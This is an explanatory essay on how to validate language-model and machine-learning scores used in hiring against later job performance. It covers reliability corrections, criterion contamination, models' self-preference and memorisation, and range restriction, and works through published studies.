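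Later careers are the only outcome in the lower half of the table that covers rejected applicants, and one follow-up study took them from LinkedIn profiles. Researchers have to define success, and the definition can make prediction look easier than it is. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict which startup founders succeed. It counted founders as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was bought or went public at a valuation above that. It counted them as unsuccessful if their company raised $100,000 to $4 million at the start and had no sale, stock market listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company sold for $100 million fits neither definition. Leaving out such cases makes the two groups easier to tell apart, whereas an investor has to judge every founder.

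### When the outcome is another person's decision

*RecruitBench*, a student project by Sood at Stanford University, tested how well a language model predicts interview invitations. Professional recruiters found and submitted 1,594 candidates for 18 openings at startups. The hiring teams reviewed the résumés and interviewed 496 candidates (31%), though the rate ranged from 12% to 53% across jobs. The recruiters had already removed obviously unsuitable people, so the task was to choose among plausible candidates.

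Sood tested GPT-5.2 with four prompts. In the simplest, the model scored the résumé against the job. The other three prompts added similar candidates whom the company had accepted before, instructions to judge as the hiring manager would (based on a transcript of the manager describing the ideal candidate), or both. The last column below shows the AUC converted to a correlation, assuming that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread among the people who did and didn't get an interview.

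| Method | AUC | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword method | .545 | .07 |
| GPT-5.2, résumé and job only | .620 | .19 |
| With similar accepted candidates | .630 | .21 |
| With the manager's preferences | .660 | .26 |
| With both | .685 | .30 |

The test set had 470 candidates, about 142 of whom got interviews, so each of the GPT-5.2 figures has a 95% interval of about ±.055. The AUC also pools all 18 jobs, so it compares candidates for different jobs. A model can raise its AUC by giving higher scores to everyone who applied to a company that interviews half its candidates. An employer needs to rank candidates within one job, and results varied widely between jobs. With the simplest prompt, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0 to .84.

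The largest single improvement came from information about the hiring manager, not the candidates. We should expect this when the outcome is the manager's decision. If a manager undervalues career changers, a model that also undervalues them will get a higher AUC than one that correctly spots the good ones. The study shows that a language model can anticipate a hiring team's choices moderately well, and that a description of the team's preferences helps. It can't show whether the people the team chose were better at the job than those it turned down. Sood acknowledges that recruiters' incentives, company politics and market conditions also influence who advances.

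Sood ran the same four set-ups on 26 artificial résumés, such as a perfect match or a list of keywords with no evidence behind them, and got AUCs between .938 and .980. Artificial résumés are easier to judge, partly because their quality varies so much and partly because their correct answers contain no human error. Real hiring decisions contain error, so even a perfect judge of candidates would have an AUC below 1. Nobody knows how far below, because no second hiring team reviewed the same people. An employer could find out cheaply by having two managers decide independently on a sample of candidates.

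### Correcting for an unreliable outcome

Because random error in the outcome lowers the validity coefficient, researchers often estimate what it would have been with an error-free outcome:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the outcome)

Suppose a model's interview scores correlate .25 with ratings by one supervisor, and such ratings have a reliability of .52. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability raises the correlation to .25/√.52, or .35. Researchers don't make the same correction for the scores, because the employer will have to use them with their errors.

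The correction can't make a small study more informative. If the correlation of .25 came from 80 people, its 95% interval runs from .03 to .45, and dividing both ends by √.52 widens it to .04 to .62. The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the assumed reliability, which most studies take from elsewhere.

| Assumed reliability | Typical use | An observed .25 becomes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
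| .48 | Ratings in complex jobs | .36 | 44% |
| .52 | Traditional value for supervisors' ratings | .35 | 39% |
| .60 | More cautious value for ratings | .32 | 29% |
| .65 | Updated average for ratings | .31 | 24% |
| .80 | Objective measures | .28 | 12% |

The traditional value is .52, the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues preferred .60, reasoning that validation studies mostly cover simpler jobs, where supervisors agree more, and that it is better to underestimate validity than to overestimate it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples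 and found .65 overall, with .57 for managers and .68 for other employees. It advises researchers to use a value for the particular kind of job, or from their own organisation, instead of one overall average.

Some psychologists object to the correction itself. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, argue that a measure that is about half error is too poor to correct. They point out that, after correction, several tests together appear to explain a suspiciously large share of performance. Dividing r by √.52 divides the share of variance explained by .52, so a set of tests that explains 30% of the variance in the actual ratings explains 58% after the correction. Shen (2014) defended the .52, which rests on 40 studies and 14,650 employees, as an empirical finding that others could test. An employer can also improve the measurement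 by adding raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of .68 and the average of three has .76.

Another objection is that supervisors may disagree because they see different things. *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, by Murphy and DeShon, argues that differences between raters are systematic and so are not random error. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues give the example of an employee whom one supervisor knows from client work and another from logistics. They also cite provisional reliabilities of around .8 from studies in which two raters watched the same person at the same time, which suggests that much of the usual disagreement comes from seeing different work. If half of the .48 that the traditional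 value treats as error is information, the reliability is .76 and the correction adds only 15%.

Which value is right depends on what the employer wants to predict. Suppose the employee is good with clients and bad at logistics, and both supervisors are right. If the job involves both kinds of work, either rating alone is an unreliable measure of overall performance, so the low value is appropriate. If the new hire will only work with clients, the logistics supervisor's opinion is irrelevant, and correcting for the disagreement would exaggerate the score's validity.

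### Criterion contamination

The correction assumes that errors in the outcome are unrelated to the score. This assumption often fails because of criterion contamination, in which the outcome measure is influenced by something other than what it should measure. The correction then also enlarges the effect of the contamination.

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) describes a classic case of contamination, in which a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates the employee's decision-making. The test score may influence the rating as much as the employee's actual ability does. Even a small effect matters. If a score is unrelated to performance, but supervisors have seen it and it accounts for 4% of the variance in their ratings, the validity coefficient will be .20, and correcting for a rating reliability of .52 raises it to .28.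 The bias is normally upward, although a supervisor who expects too much of a high scorer could be disappointed and give a lower rating.

The best protection is to hide the scores from everyone who rates the employees. If it is too late for that, researchers can ask supervisors what they knew and compute the coefficient separately for those who had and hadn't seen the scores. This comparison needs a large sample, because even with 80 employees in each group, the two coefficients have to differ by about .3 to be significantly different. The same problem can arise earlier in hiring, if a hiring manager hears about the scores from a recruiter.

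Hiding the scores from supervisors isn't enough if the employer has already used them to hand out opportunities. If high scorers get the best clients or extra training, they will perform better, and the coefficient will rise even if the scores alone would not have predicted performance. The supervisors' ratings are accurate in this case, so replacing them with output figures would not remove the bias. If low scorers get the extra training instead, the coefficient will fall. Where the employer applied a cut-off, such as training for everyone who scored 70 or more, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below it. Their scores are nearly the same, so a jump in performance at the cut-off must come mostly from the training. Without a cut-off, the employer would have to assign the training at random or keep the scores out of the decision.

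A language model may now have had a part in both the score and the outcome. A survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, described in TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. If the same model scores applications and later rates employees, any quirk in its judgment of a person can appear in both the scores and the ratings. If error makes up half of the variance in each, and the errors correlate .20, the shared error alone adds .10 to the coefficient. Using a different company's model for the reviews may not help much, since different models make similar errors.

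Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) started from 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common. Models preferred their own versions to the human-written equivalents 67% to 82% of the time. The preference looks much smaller on a rating scale. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring model also saw the CV, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. Well-matched candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones. A slight preference can decide most choices between two nearly identical documents, which would explain why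 the two results look so different.

Self-preference could contaminate a validation study if the same person uses the employer's favoured model to write an application and, after being hired, a self-assessment. Both would be rated slightly higher as a result. Researchers can check for this by recording which reviews involved a model and computing the coefficient without them, or by having people who haven't seen the model's ratings re-rate a sample. Model-written reviews may also hide real differences between employees and lower the coefficient, because language models tend to give lenient, bunched ratings.

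Fluent writing can make the score correlate with the outcome even if no AI is used in the review. A model may give well-written applications higher scores, and a supervisor may think better of people who send clear emails. This is a legitimate reason for the score to predict performance if writing matters in the job, but otherwise the correlation overstates how well the score predicts performance. Suppose the score correlates .30 with supervisors' ratings, and an independent measure of writing quality correlates .50 with the score and .40 with the ratings. Controlling for writing quality reduces the correlation between score and ratings to .13.

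Chen and Xiao (2026) test this more directly in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They created 102 artificial candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, including a version with AI-polished prose, using software to check that the facts stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the six small open models they tested, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but changing the presentation altered the result of 29.6% of its comparisons between two candidates. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and a trivial difference in scores can flip their order. An employer could do something similar with real applicants by rewriting every application in one plain style, scoring it again and recomputing the validity coefficient. If the coefficient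 falls, some of the original score's validity came from style.

The model's training text may also include the person or the outcome, so that it partly recalls what happened instead of predicting it. This makes the coefficient too high. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, demonstrates the problem by asking GPT-4o to complete the descriptions of 10,000 bills in the US Congress from their first halves. GPT-4o reproduced 344 exactly. It still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything later than the date of the bill, so prompting did not solve the problem. These exact completions are better evidence of recall than GPT-4o's accuracy of 91% to 93% at predicting which bills passed, which the guide also cites. About 93% of the bills failed in the House and 94% in the Senate, so answering "failed" every time would have been more accurate.

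Models can sometimes identify a person from their career history. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues gave models the education and job records of 300 successful founders and asked who they were. DeepSeek-R1, with no web access, identified 17.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77.0%. After the researchers removed names of institutions, disguised dates and grouped rare details, the figures fell to 1.3% and 15.1%. In smaller tests, the models were about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders. A model could therefore appear to predict success just by giving higher scores to people it recognised.

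Researchers can test for recall by asking for the outcome without supplying the evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this for company results. If the model's answers are right more often than chance, it must have absorbed the outcomes in training. For applicants, researchers can give the model only a name and a former employer, ask what the person did next, and check whether the validity coefficient is higher among people for whom it answers correctly. Removing identifying details and turning off web search both help. It is safer to use an open model whose weights were published before the outcomes happened. Scoring people now and waiting for the outcomes also works, which is one of the main advantages of a predictive study. Outside researchers who want to use old data have few options because, as *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* points out,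 large collections of résumés with a known correct ranking are hard to get, especially ones that developers haven't already used for training.

### Ratings or measured output

Critics think supervisors' ratings are too biased to validate anything. LeBreton and colleagues call them "fundamentally flawed". In two samples of 392 and 342 employees, Jackson and colleagues found that effects related to the rater explained more than 49% of the variance in ratings. The employee's general standing explained just over 27%, and differences between aspects of performance, such as teamwork and communication, explained between 1% and 11%. In *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, Lefkowitz and Battista (1995) found that supervisors' liking for an employee was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, independent of the employee's ability.

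Supervisors may like people for being reliable and helpful, which an ability test doesn't measure, so liking isn't always bias. If the score being validated is unrelated to likeability, liking acts as noise in the supervisors' ratings and lowers the coefficient. An interview score probably is related to likeability, since a charming applicant may impress both the interviewer and the future boss. Validating against ratings could therefore exaggerate accuracy more for a tool that scores interviews than for one that scores work samples.

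The case for ratings is that output figures cover only part of most jobs. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) describes an attempt to cover the whole of job performance by collecting the measures that researchers had used for it. Sales or calls handled would be a small part of that collection. Ratings can take account of a salesperson who trains colleagues or a programmer who prevents problems. Output figures can also be unreliable. In complex jobs, the test-retest reliability of objective measures is about .50, far below the .80 that researchers often assume.

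Supervisors' ratings and objective measures of performance overlap only moderately. Heneman's 1986 meta-analysis found a corrected correlation of .27 between them, and one by Bommer and colleagues in 1995 found .39. In the later study, the correlation was much higher when both covered the same aspect of performance, which suggests that the low average comes partly from measuring different things and not only from supervisors' mistakes.

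Because ratings and output correlate at .39, evidence that a score predicts one is weak evidence that it predicts the other. If a score correlates .30 with ratings and is related to output only through what the ratings capture, its correlation with output is .30 × .39, or about .12. A vendor that has validated a tool against appraisals hasn't shown that the tool will raise sales.

Objective measures can be biased too. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* combined 53 samples of Black and White employees who had both objective measures and subjective ratings, and found about the same average gap between the groups in both. That counts against the idea that prejudiced ratings explain the whole gap. But the objective measures included absenteeism and cognitive tests as well as actual performance, and unequal assignments could lower both a person's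 output and their rating.

An employer that can collect both supervisor ratings and a countable output, such as sales, should report a coefficient for each. A supervisor's liking for an employee can bias a rating but can't directly change a sales total. Sales also depend on territory, and a supervisor who knows that one territory is easier than another can allow for this in the rating. A score that predicts both measures is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of either bias. Where there is no countable output, the cheapest improvement is an independent rating from a second supervisor, provided that neither supervisor has seen the scores.

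## Studies of people already in the job

A concurrent study, which tests current staff, is the quickest way to check a score against real performance because the employer already has their appraisals and sometimes their output figures. In *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models*, Du, Xin and Wang (2026) interviewed 40 team leaders at a software outsourcing company within one month and already had their performance data for the previous three months.

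Studying current employees is faster, but they differ from applicants in ways that can raise or lower the correlation between scores and job performance. Some employees will answer carelessly because they have no job to win, and this usually lowers the correlation. But if the employees who take a voluntary test seriously are also the ones who work hard, the score partly measures willingness to make an effort, and the correlation rises. Nearly all applicants make an effort, so this increase would disappear in real hiring.

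Experience also changes the answers. Someone with five years in a sales team has better stories about difficult customers than a newcomer, and probably sells more. If time in the job correlates .40 with the score and .30 with performance, it creates a correlation of .12 between score and performance, even if the score measures nothing else relevant to performance. Researchers can reduce this effect by testing people who started at about the same time, or by controlling for time in the job.

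The performance also comes before the score, so the outcome can influence the score. A manager who has just had an excellent quarter has a recent success to describe and the confidence to describe it well. Hiding the scores from supervisors does not prevent this effect, which is the reverse of criterion contamination.

Finally, the sample is incomplete because the employer rejected applicants it thought unsuitable, dismissed some of its weakest employees and lost some of its strongest to rivals. The people who remain are more alike than the applicants were, a problem called range restriction.

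### Trained scorers

In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates in professional jobs at a large technology company to take a test of interpersonal and decision-making skills. The 3,174 who took it recorded spoken answers to five connected workplace scenarios, as if they were applying for a job like their own. Forty raters trained in occupational psychology scored the recordings on seven skills, such as active listening. The researchers then transcribed the speech with software and fitted BERT, a language model from 2018, to reproduce the raters' average scores from the transcripts.

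The validity coefficients are based on far fewer than 3,174 people. The researchers kept 1,709 people who had scores from at least five raters and fitted the model to 1,196 of them. Of the rest, 290 had usable performance ratings, which their managers gave for the study.

| Scores | Managers' rating of overall performance | Managers' rating of interpersonal and decision-making skills |
|---|---|---|
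| Human raters' average | .13 | .14 |
| Model's average | .12 | .15 |
| Number of words spoken | −.01 | .02 |

The model predicted performance as well as the raters did, but neither predicted it well. With 290 people, the 95% interval for the model's correlation of .12 runs from just above zero to .23. Dividing the correlation by √.52 to correct for unreliability in the managers' ratings raises it to .17, and correcting for range restriction raises it to .23.

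The participants had little reason to try hard. Their reward was an icon on their internal company profile. The average recording lasted 43 seconds, although the instructions asked for answers of one to two minutes. Applicants would presumably say more, so the simulation might work better in real hiring. Differences in experience are less of a concern than usual because everyone had joined recently.

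Liu and colleagues report that the raters' averages had a high reliability, .91 to .94, but one rater's scores had a reliability of only .21 to .29. The Spearman–Brown formula gives .91 to .94 from those single-rater figures if 40 raters score each person, but no more than six did. For five or six raters, it gives about .57 to .71. The highest agreement one could expect from a perfectly consistent model is then about .76 to .84. The model's agreement with the raters on individual skills was .66 to .74 among people it had not seen, so it had learned most of what it could from the ratings.

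The researchers also tested the simulation's incremental validity among 135 people in one job. The company's existing tests explained 2.4% of the variance in performance ratings, and adding the simulation raised this to 5.2%, a barely significant increase. The comparison favours the simulation because the company had used the existing tests, but not the simulation, to hire these people. Range restriction therefore weakened the existing tests' correlation with performance more than the simulation's.

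*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) includes six studies, one of which is the Amazon researchers' study. Another tested automated scoring on an assessment centre, where trained assessors score simulated work exercises. Managers read emails and company documents on a simulated desktop and replied by email, for example to coach an employee who was always late. The researchers fitted three models to the assessors' ratings of 2,522 managers. Two use older text analysis that counts words and phrases, and the third is BERT.

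They then scored the replies of 157 other managers at four US companies. Supervisors had rated these managers' performance in the same four-month period in 2010. The coefficients come from one exercise in coaching and one in influencing people.

| Scores | Coaching | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | .16 | .19 |
| Word and phrase counts | .25 | .22 |
| Word and phrase counts, relevant sentences only | .26 | .22 |
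| BERT | .27 | .24 |

All three scorers predicted supervisors' ratings better than the assessors did, even though the scorers had been trained to copy the assessors' ratings. An assessor's rating reflects both a standard that assessors share and the assessor's own mood, attention and quirks. The managers' replies contain no information about the assessor's mood, so a scorer fitted to thousands of ratings learns mainly the shared standard.

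A single assessor's score for an exercise had a reliability of .51. Removing all the random error would raise the assessors' validity to an estimated .16/√.51, or .22, for coaching and to .27 for influencing. The gain is about half of BERT's advantage in coaching and more than its whole advantage in influencing. An employer could get some of the same benefit by averaging several assessors' scores, at a much higher cost.

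The sample is too small to establish that BERT predicts better than the assessors. If the two sets of scores correlate about .6, a gap as large as the one between .27 and .16 would arise by chance about 12% of the time in a sample of 156 people. There is better evidence that BERT adds to the assessors' scores. When Koenig and colleagues combined the two, BERT's scores significantly improved the prediction for both exercises, while the assessors' scores added almost nothing to BERT's.

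BERT's scores correlated .74 on average with the length of the reply, against .50 for the assessors' scores. The researchers argue that replies are longer when they deal with more of the problem. Length alone could explain BERT's .27 correlation with job performance only if length itself correlated about .36 with performance, which would make word count a better predictor than BERT. In the technology company's simulation, length was unrelated to performance.

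### Replacing human assessors

Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, asked whether machine scores could replace some assessors. They studied 96 MBA students at a European business school and used instructors' ratings seven months later as the outcome. Although this is a predictive study of students, it belongs here because it compares human and machine scores of the same performances in more detail than the employee studies do.

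Each student did 18 three-minute role-plays, such as calming an angry police inspector who objects to the safety plan for an event. The person playing the other part rated the student, and other assessors rated a recording. The scorer used older text analysis. It used a regression to combine counts of words and word pairs with numerical summaries of each sentence's meaning from a small neural network. The researchers scored each student with a version of the scorer fitted to the other 95.

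| Scores, averaged over 18 role-plays | Correlation with instructors' ratings |
|---|---|
| All human assessors | .57 |
| Role-player and machine | .55 |
| Role-player only | .53 |
| Machine only | .47 |

Hickman and colleagues conclude that the machine could replace the assessors who watch the recordings. The table also supports dropping those assessors without using a machine, since the role-player has to be there anyway and the role-player's ratings alone did nearly as well as everyone's together. Validity would have fallen by .04 without the machine and by .02 with it. Differences this small could easily be chance in a group of 96.

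The machine's overall scores correlated .77 with the assessors', but this figure calls for caution because a formula that used only the number of words the student spoke also reached .77. The researchers preferred the text-based scorer because its scores for individual role-plays depended much less on length.

These coefficients are far higher than those from the employee studies, and one likely reason is the amount of material. For a single role-play, the machine's score correlated only .19 on average with the instructors' ratings. The average of k scores that each have validity v, and that correlate m with one another, has validity

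v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)m))

If each of the 18 role-plays has a validity of .19, a correlation of about .11 between role-plays gives the observed combined validity of .47. Six role-plays would have given about .37. A model that scores five 43-second answers has much less material to judge.

*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Consulting Psychology Journal* in which Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker used older text analysis on a larger scale. They analysed 33 million words that 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs had written in online assessment centres between 2012 and 2021. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, produced 38 themes, and psychologists labelled these as competencies such as "strategic thinking". The researchers then trained software on experts' examples of each competency. The software recognised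 the competencies with a precision of .92 and a recall of .91, but these figures measure how well it finds labelled behaviours in a text and don't show how the writers later performed.

The software's overall scores correlated .63 with those of three very experienced assessors. That figure comes from 1,168 new applicants at 52 organisations, so it is evidence only of agreement with the assessors. The test against a career outcome involved 80 leaders at an international manufacturing company, whom the researchers assessed during a talent review. A study of that size is likely to detect a correlation only if the true value is about .30 or more, a higher correlation than any human or machine score reached in the two employee studies above.

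### Prompted models

The scorers described so far all learned from human ratings. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues compared a trained scorer with a prompted model, Llama 3.1. A chatbot asked 88 working adults and 130 students 15 questions about their past behavior, three for each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The adults came from an online research panel and worked for many employers. The prompt gave Llama the question, the person's answer and descriptions of the answers that deserved each rating from 1 to 5. Three people rated the answers on the same scale.

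Llama agreed with the human raters better than the trained scorer did, although it was given none of their ratings. Its scores had an average correlation with the raters' scores of .73 among the adults and .68 among the students, compared with .66 and .55 for the trained scorer. The trained scorer was trained on at most a few hundred interviews, some of them translated from Swiss German, so a larger training set might have narrowed the gap.

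The outcomes are the weak part of the study, because the participants rated themselves. Averaging the correlations over the five traits gives these results for the 88 adults:

| Scores | Own rating of task performance | Own report of helping beyond job duties |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | .56 | .24 |
| Human raters | .16 | .24 |
| Trained scorer | .11 | .23 |
| Llama 3.1 | .17 | .18 |

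The questionnaire's correlation of .56 is much too high to believe as a measure of validity. The same people filled in the questionnaire and rated their own performance, so those with a high opinion of themselves scored well on both. The other rows have less of this problem because someone else scored the answers, but a correlation of .17 with people's opinions of their own work is weak evidence about the work. With 88 people, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −.04 to .37.

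Sylvara and colleagues stress that the model's scores predicted outcomes beyond what the questionnaire predicted. They tested this for five traits, six outcomes and two groups of people, which makes 60 tests for Llama. Nine were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Four of the nine concerned helping beyond job duties, and none concerned task performance. The scores probably do add some predictive information, but the pattern varied between the two groups, and the results don't justify building a hiring tool around a single trait.

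Participants' low effort may have hidden a stronger relationship. They typed an average of 48 words per question to the chatbot, while people who answered the same questions aloud in an earlier mock job interview averaged 166. Speaking is easier than typing, and the earlier participants were practising for real applications and expected detailed feedback. The chatbot also never asked follow-up questions, which might have drawn out more detail.

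*A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches* (Couvillion, 2025), an Auburn University dissertation, makes a similar comparison. Couvillion trained scorers of workplace competencies on 636 full-time employees from the online panel Prolific. She then used them, and a language model given four kinds of prompt, to score 103 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes in China. The language model's scores agreed better with other measures of the same competencies than the trained scorers' did, and they improved the prediction of outcomes more. The abstract gives no coefficients, and the rest of the dissertation is under embargo until December 2030.

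The design favored the prompted model. The trained scorers had learned from online panel members and were tested on Chinese MBA students, while the prompted model used no training sample. This is a fair test for an employer that would have to buy a scorer trained on other people, but an employer with ratings of thousands of its own applicants would want to see both methods tested on those applicants.

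Du and colleagues combined prompting with training. In interviews of about two hours each, 40 team leaders at a company described important events in their careers. According to company records, 18 of them were in a high-performance group and 22 in an average one. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-Max, a Chinese language model, to list what each leader had done and thought during each event. Software then measured how similar these lists were to the descriptions of 20 groups of competencies, such as communicating effectively.

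Up to this point the method used no performance data. The researchers then used the two performance groups to decide how much weight to give thoughts and actions, and to find the competencies on which the high performers scored higher. A leader's final score was their average score on those competencies. The method is therefore closer to a trained scorer than to a prompted model, although a prompted model read the transcripts.

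To test it, they split the leaders into four sets of ten, built the scorer on three sets, scored the fourth, and repeated this until they had scored everyone. The average AUC was .715, and the rank correlation with performance was .35. When human experts read the transcripts and made the lists, with the other steps unchanged, the figures were .721 and .351.

Du and colleagues regard this as strong predictive validity, which is too generous. With 18 and 22 people in the groups, the AUC has a 95% interval from roughly .55 to .88. They also tried five to ten competencies and chose nine because it gave the best results on the leaders they were testing, so they used the same leaders to tune the scorer and to test it. Choosing the number using only the other 30 would have made the test cleaner.

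Their own checks show that the results are unstable. When they replaced the list of competencies with two others, the AUC for the language model's notes stayed between .69 and .73, but the AUC for the experts' notes fell to .50, which is chance. Random variation among 40 people explains this at least as well as their interpretation that the language model is more robust. The experts' notes were the same in each case, and if those notes contained information that separated good leaders from average ones, a different list of competencies should not have removed all of it.

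### Model scores and human scores of the same answers

The table brings together the studies in which people and a model scored the same material and the researchers compared both with an outcome.

| Study | People with outcomes | Scorer | Outcome | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 290 employees | Trained (BERT) | Managers' ratings | .13 | .12 |
| Koenig and colleagues, coaching | 156 managers | Trained (BERT) | Supervisors' ratings | .16 | .27 |
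| Koenig and colleagues, influencing | 156 managers | Trained (BERT) | Supervisors' ratings | .19 | .24 |
| Hickman and colleagues | 96 students | Trained (older text analysis) | Instructors' ratings | .57 | .47 |
| Sylvara and colleagues | 88 adults | Prompted (Llama 3.1) | Own ratings | .16 | .17 |
| Du and colleagues | 40 team leaders | Prompted, with fitted weights | Performance group | .35 | .35 |

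The models did about as well as the human raters. This is evidence on whether a model's departures from human raters help or hurt, which agreement figures don't show. The partial correlation p from the earlier formula is about .03 for the technology company's simulation, .22 and .15 for the two assessment-centre exercises, and .06 for the students. All four are positive and within the range of −.10 to .30 assumed in the earlier example.

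Among employees whose supervisors rated them, the human scores correlated between .13 and .19 with performance, before any corrections, so a model could match those scores and still predict performance poorly. A better model can't recover information missing from the answers, whether because they are short and careless or because the questions have little to do with the job. An employer whose current interview scores barely predict performance would save money by automating the scoring, but would still have a poor interview.

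Who ran the studies also matters. All seven researchers on the audio simulation work at Amazon, and they do not share their data. Koenig and colleagues include university researchers and employees of Modern Hire and DDI, which sell hiring assessments. Bronkhorst works for both the assessment firm Evalex Talent Solutions and the University of the Western Cape. Hickman and colleagues are academics who got their recordings through a consultancy. They cannot release the recordings but have published their analysis code. Sylvara and colleagues are all at universities, as are two of the three researchers on the team-leader study. The third works at Bill-JC Technology in Wuhan.

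Amazon's researchers reported some of the lowest coefficients, so commercial interest has not produced implausibly good figures here. The bigger risk is selective publication, because a firm that validates a tool on its own staff can see the result before deciding whether to publish it. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking a vendor for every validation study it has run on the tool.

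## Studies of people who were hired, and range restriction

A predictive study avoids most of the weaknesses of testing current staff, but rejected applicants have no job performance to compare with their scores. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this the selective labels problem. The employer can therefore compute the correlation between score and performance only among the people it hired, but it needs the correlation among all applicants, because it uses the score to choose between them.

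Developers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by counting every rejected applicant as a failure. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) avoided this in *Hiring as Exploration* because it treats the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality. A score that merely copied the recruiter's decisions would then look accurate.

### Hiring on the score itself

In the simplest case, an employer ranks applicants by score and hires from the top. Everyone it hires has a high score, so scores differ less among the hires than among the applicants. Other influences on performance, such as health or the quality of the manager, vary as much among the hires as among the applicants. The score therefore accounts for a smaller share of the differences in performance among the hires, and its correlation with performance is weaker. Psychologists call this direct range restriction.

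Suppose scores and performance are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants, the correlation between them is .30, and the employer hires the 20% with the highest scores. The hires' scores then have a standard deviation of .47. The part of their performance that the score predicts has a standard deviation of .30 × .47, or .14, and the part it doesn't predict still has a standard deviation of √(1 − .30²), or .95. The correlation among the hires is therefore .14/√(.14² + .95²), or about .15.

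Working backwards gives the correlation among applicants, R, from the correlation among hires, r:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. In this example, U is 2.14 and r is .146, so the formula gives .30.

| Share of applicants hired | U | Correlation among hires if it is .30 among applicants | Hires needed for 80% power |
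|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | .30 | 85 |
| 50% | 1.66 | .19 | 224 |
| 20% | 2.14 | .15 | 369 |
| 5% | 2.69 | .12 | 580 |
| 1% | 3.21 | .10 | 825 |

An employer that hires one applicant in five needs about 369 hires, or about 1,850 applicants, to have a good chance of detecting the relationship. The correction for range restriction, like the one for unreliable ratings, can't make up for a small sample. With 80 hires and a correlation of .146, the corrected 95% interval runs from −.16 to .63.

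In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, Hunter, Schmidt and Le say that researchers who also correct for unreliable performance ratings should do so before correcting for range restriction. The reliability figure usually comes from people already in the job, so it applies to the correlation among hires. With a reliability of .52, this order raises a correlation of .146 to .40, while the reverse order raises it to .42.

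The formula assumes that the relationship between score and performance is a straight line and that performance is equally scattered around that line at every score. Researchers can check both assumptions above the cut-off but not below it, where there are no outcomes. For example, a coding score might identify people who can't program but not distinguish between competent programmers. If all the hires could program, the score's correlation with performance among them would be zero, and so would the corrected correlation, even though the score is useful for screening. If a score is related to performance only near the top of its range, the corrected correlation is too high.

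Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, argue that researchers rarely test these assumptions. They cite a 1960 study of test scores in which Frederic Lord found that the size of measurement errors depended on a person's ability. They also suggest that a test that predicts poorly among the people an institution admits will probably predict poorly among applicants. This doesn't follow, because a correlation of .10 among hires can come from one of .30 among applicants, as the table shows. But they have a point if recruiters will go on screening résumés and the model will score only the people who pass. The employer then needs the correlation among those people, and correcting it to the full applicant pool would exaggerate how much the model helps.

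### Hiring on something else

Few employers hire on one score alone. Hunter and colleagues report that they have rarely seen a validity study with direct selection outside the military. Employers usually select on something related to the score, such as an interviewer's opinion, so the range restriction is indirect.

The direct formula can then be badly wrong. Suppose a model's scores correlate .30 with performance among applicants, but the employer ignores them and hires the top 20% on an interviewer's rating. That rating correlates .50 with the model's scores and .40 with performance. Among the hires, the model's correlation with performance falls to .17. The standard deviation of the model's scores falls by only 10%, so U is 1.11 and the direct formula raises .17 to just .19.

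The direct formula fails because the interviewer also noticed strengths that the model missed. Applicants with low model scores needed more of those strengths to be hired, which narrows the performance gap between them and the high scorers who were hired. The line relating score to performance is therefore flatter among the hires than among all applicants, whereas the formula assumes that the slope is the same in both groups.

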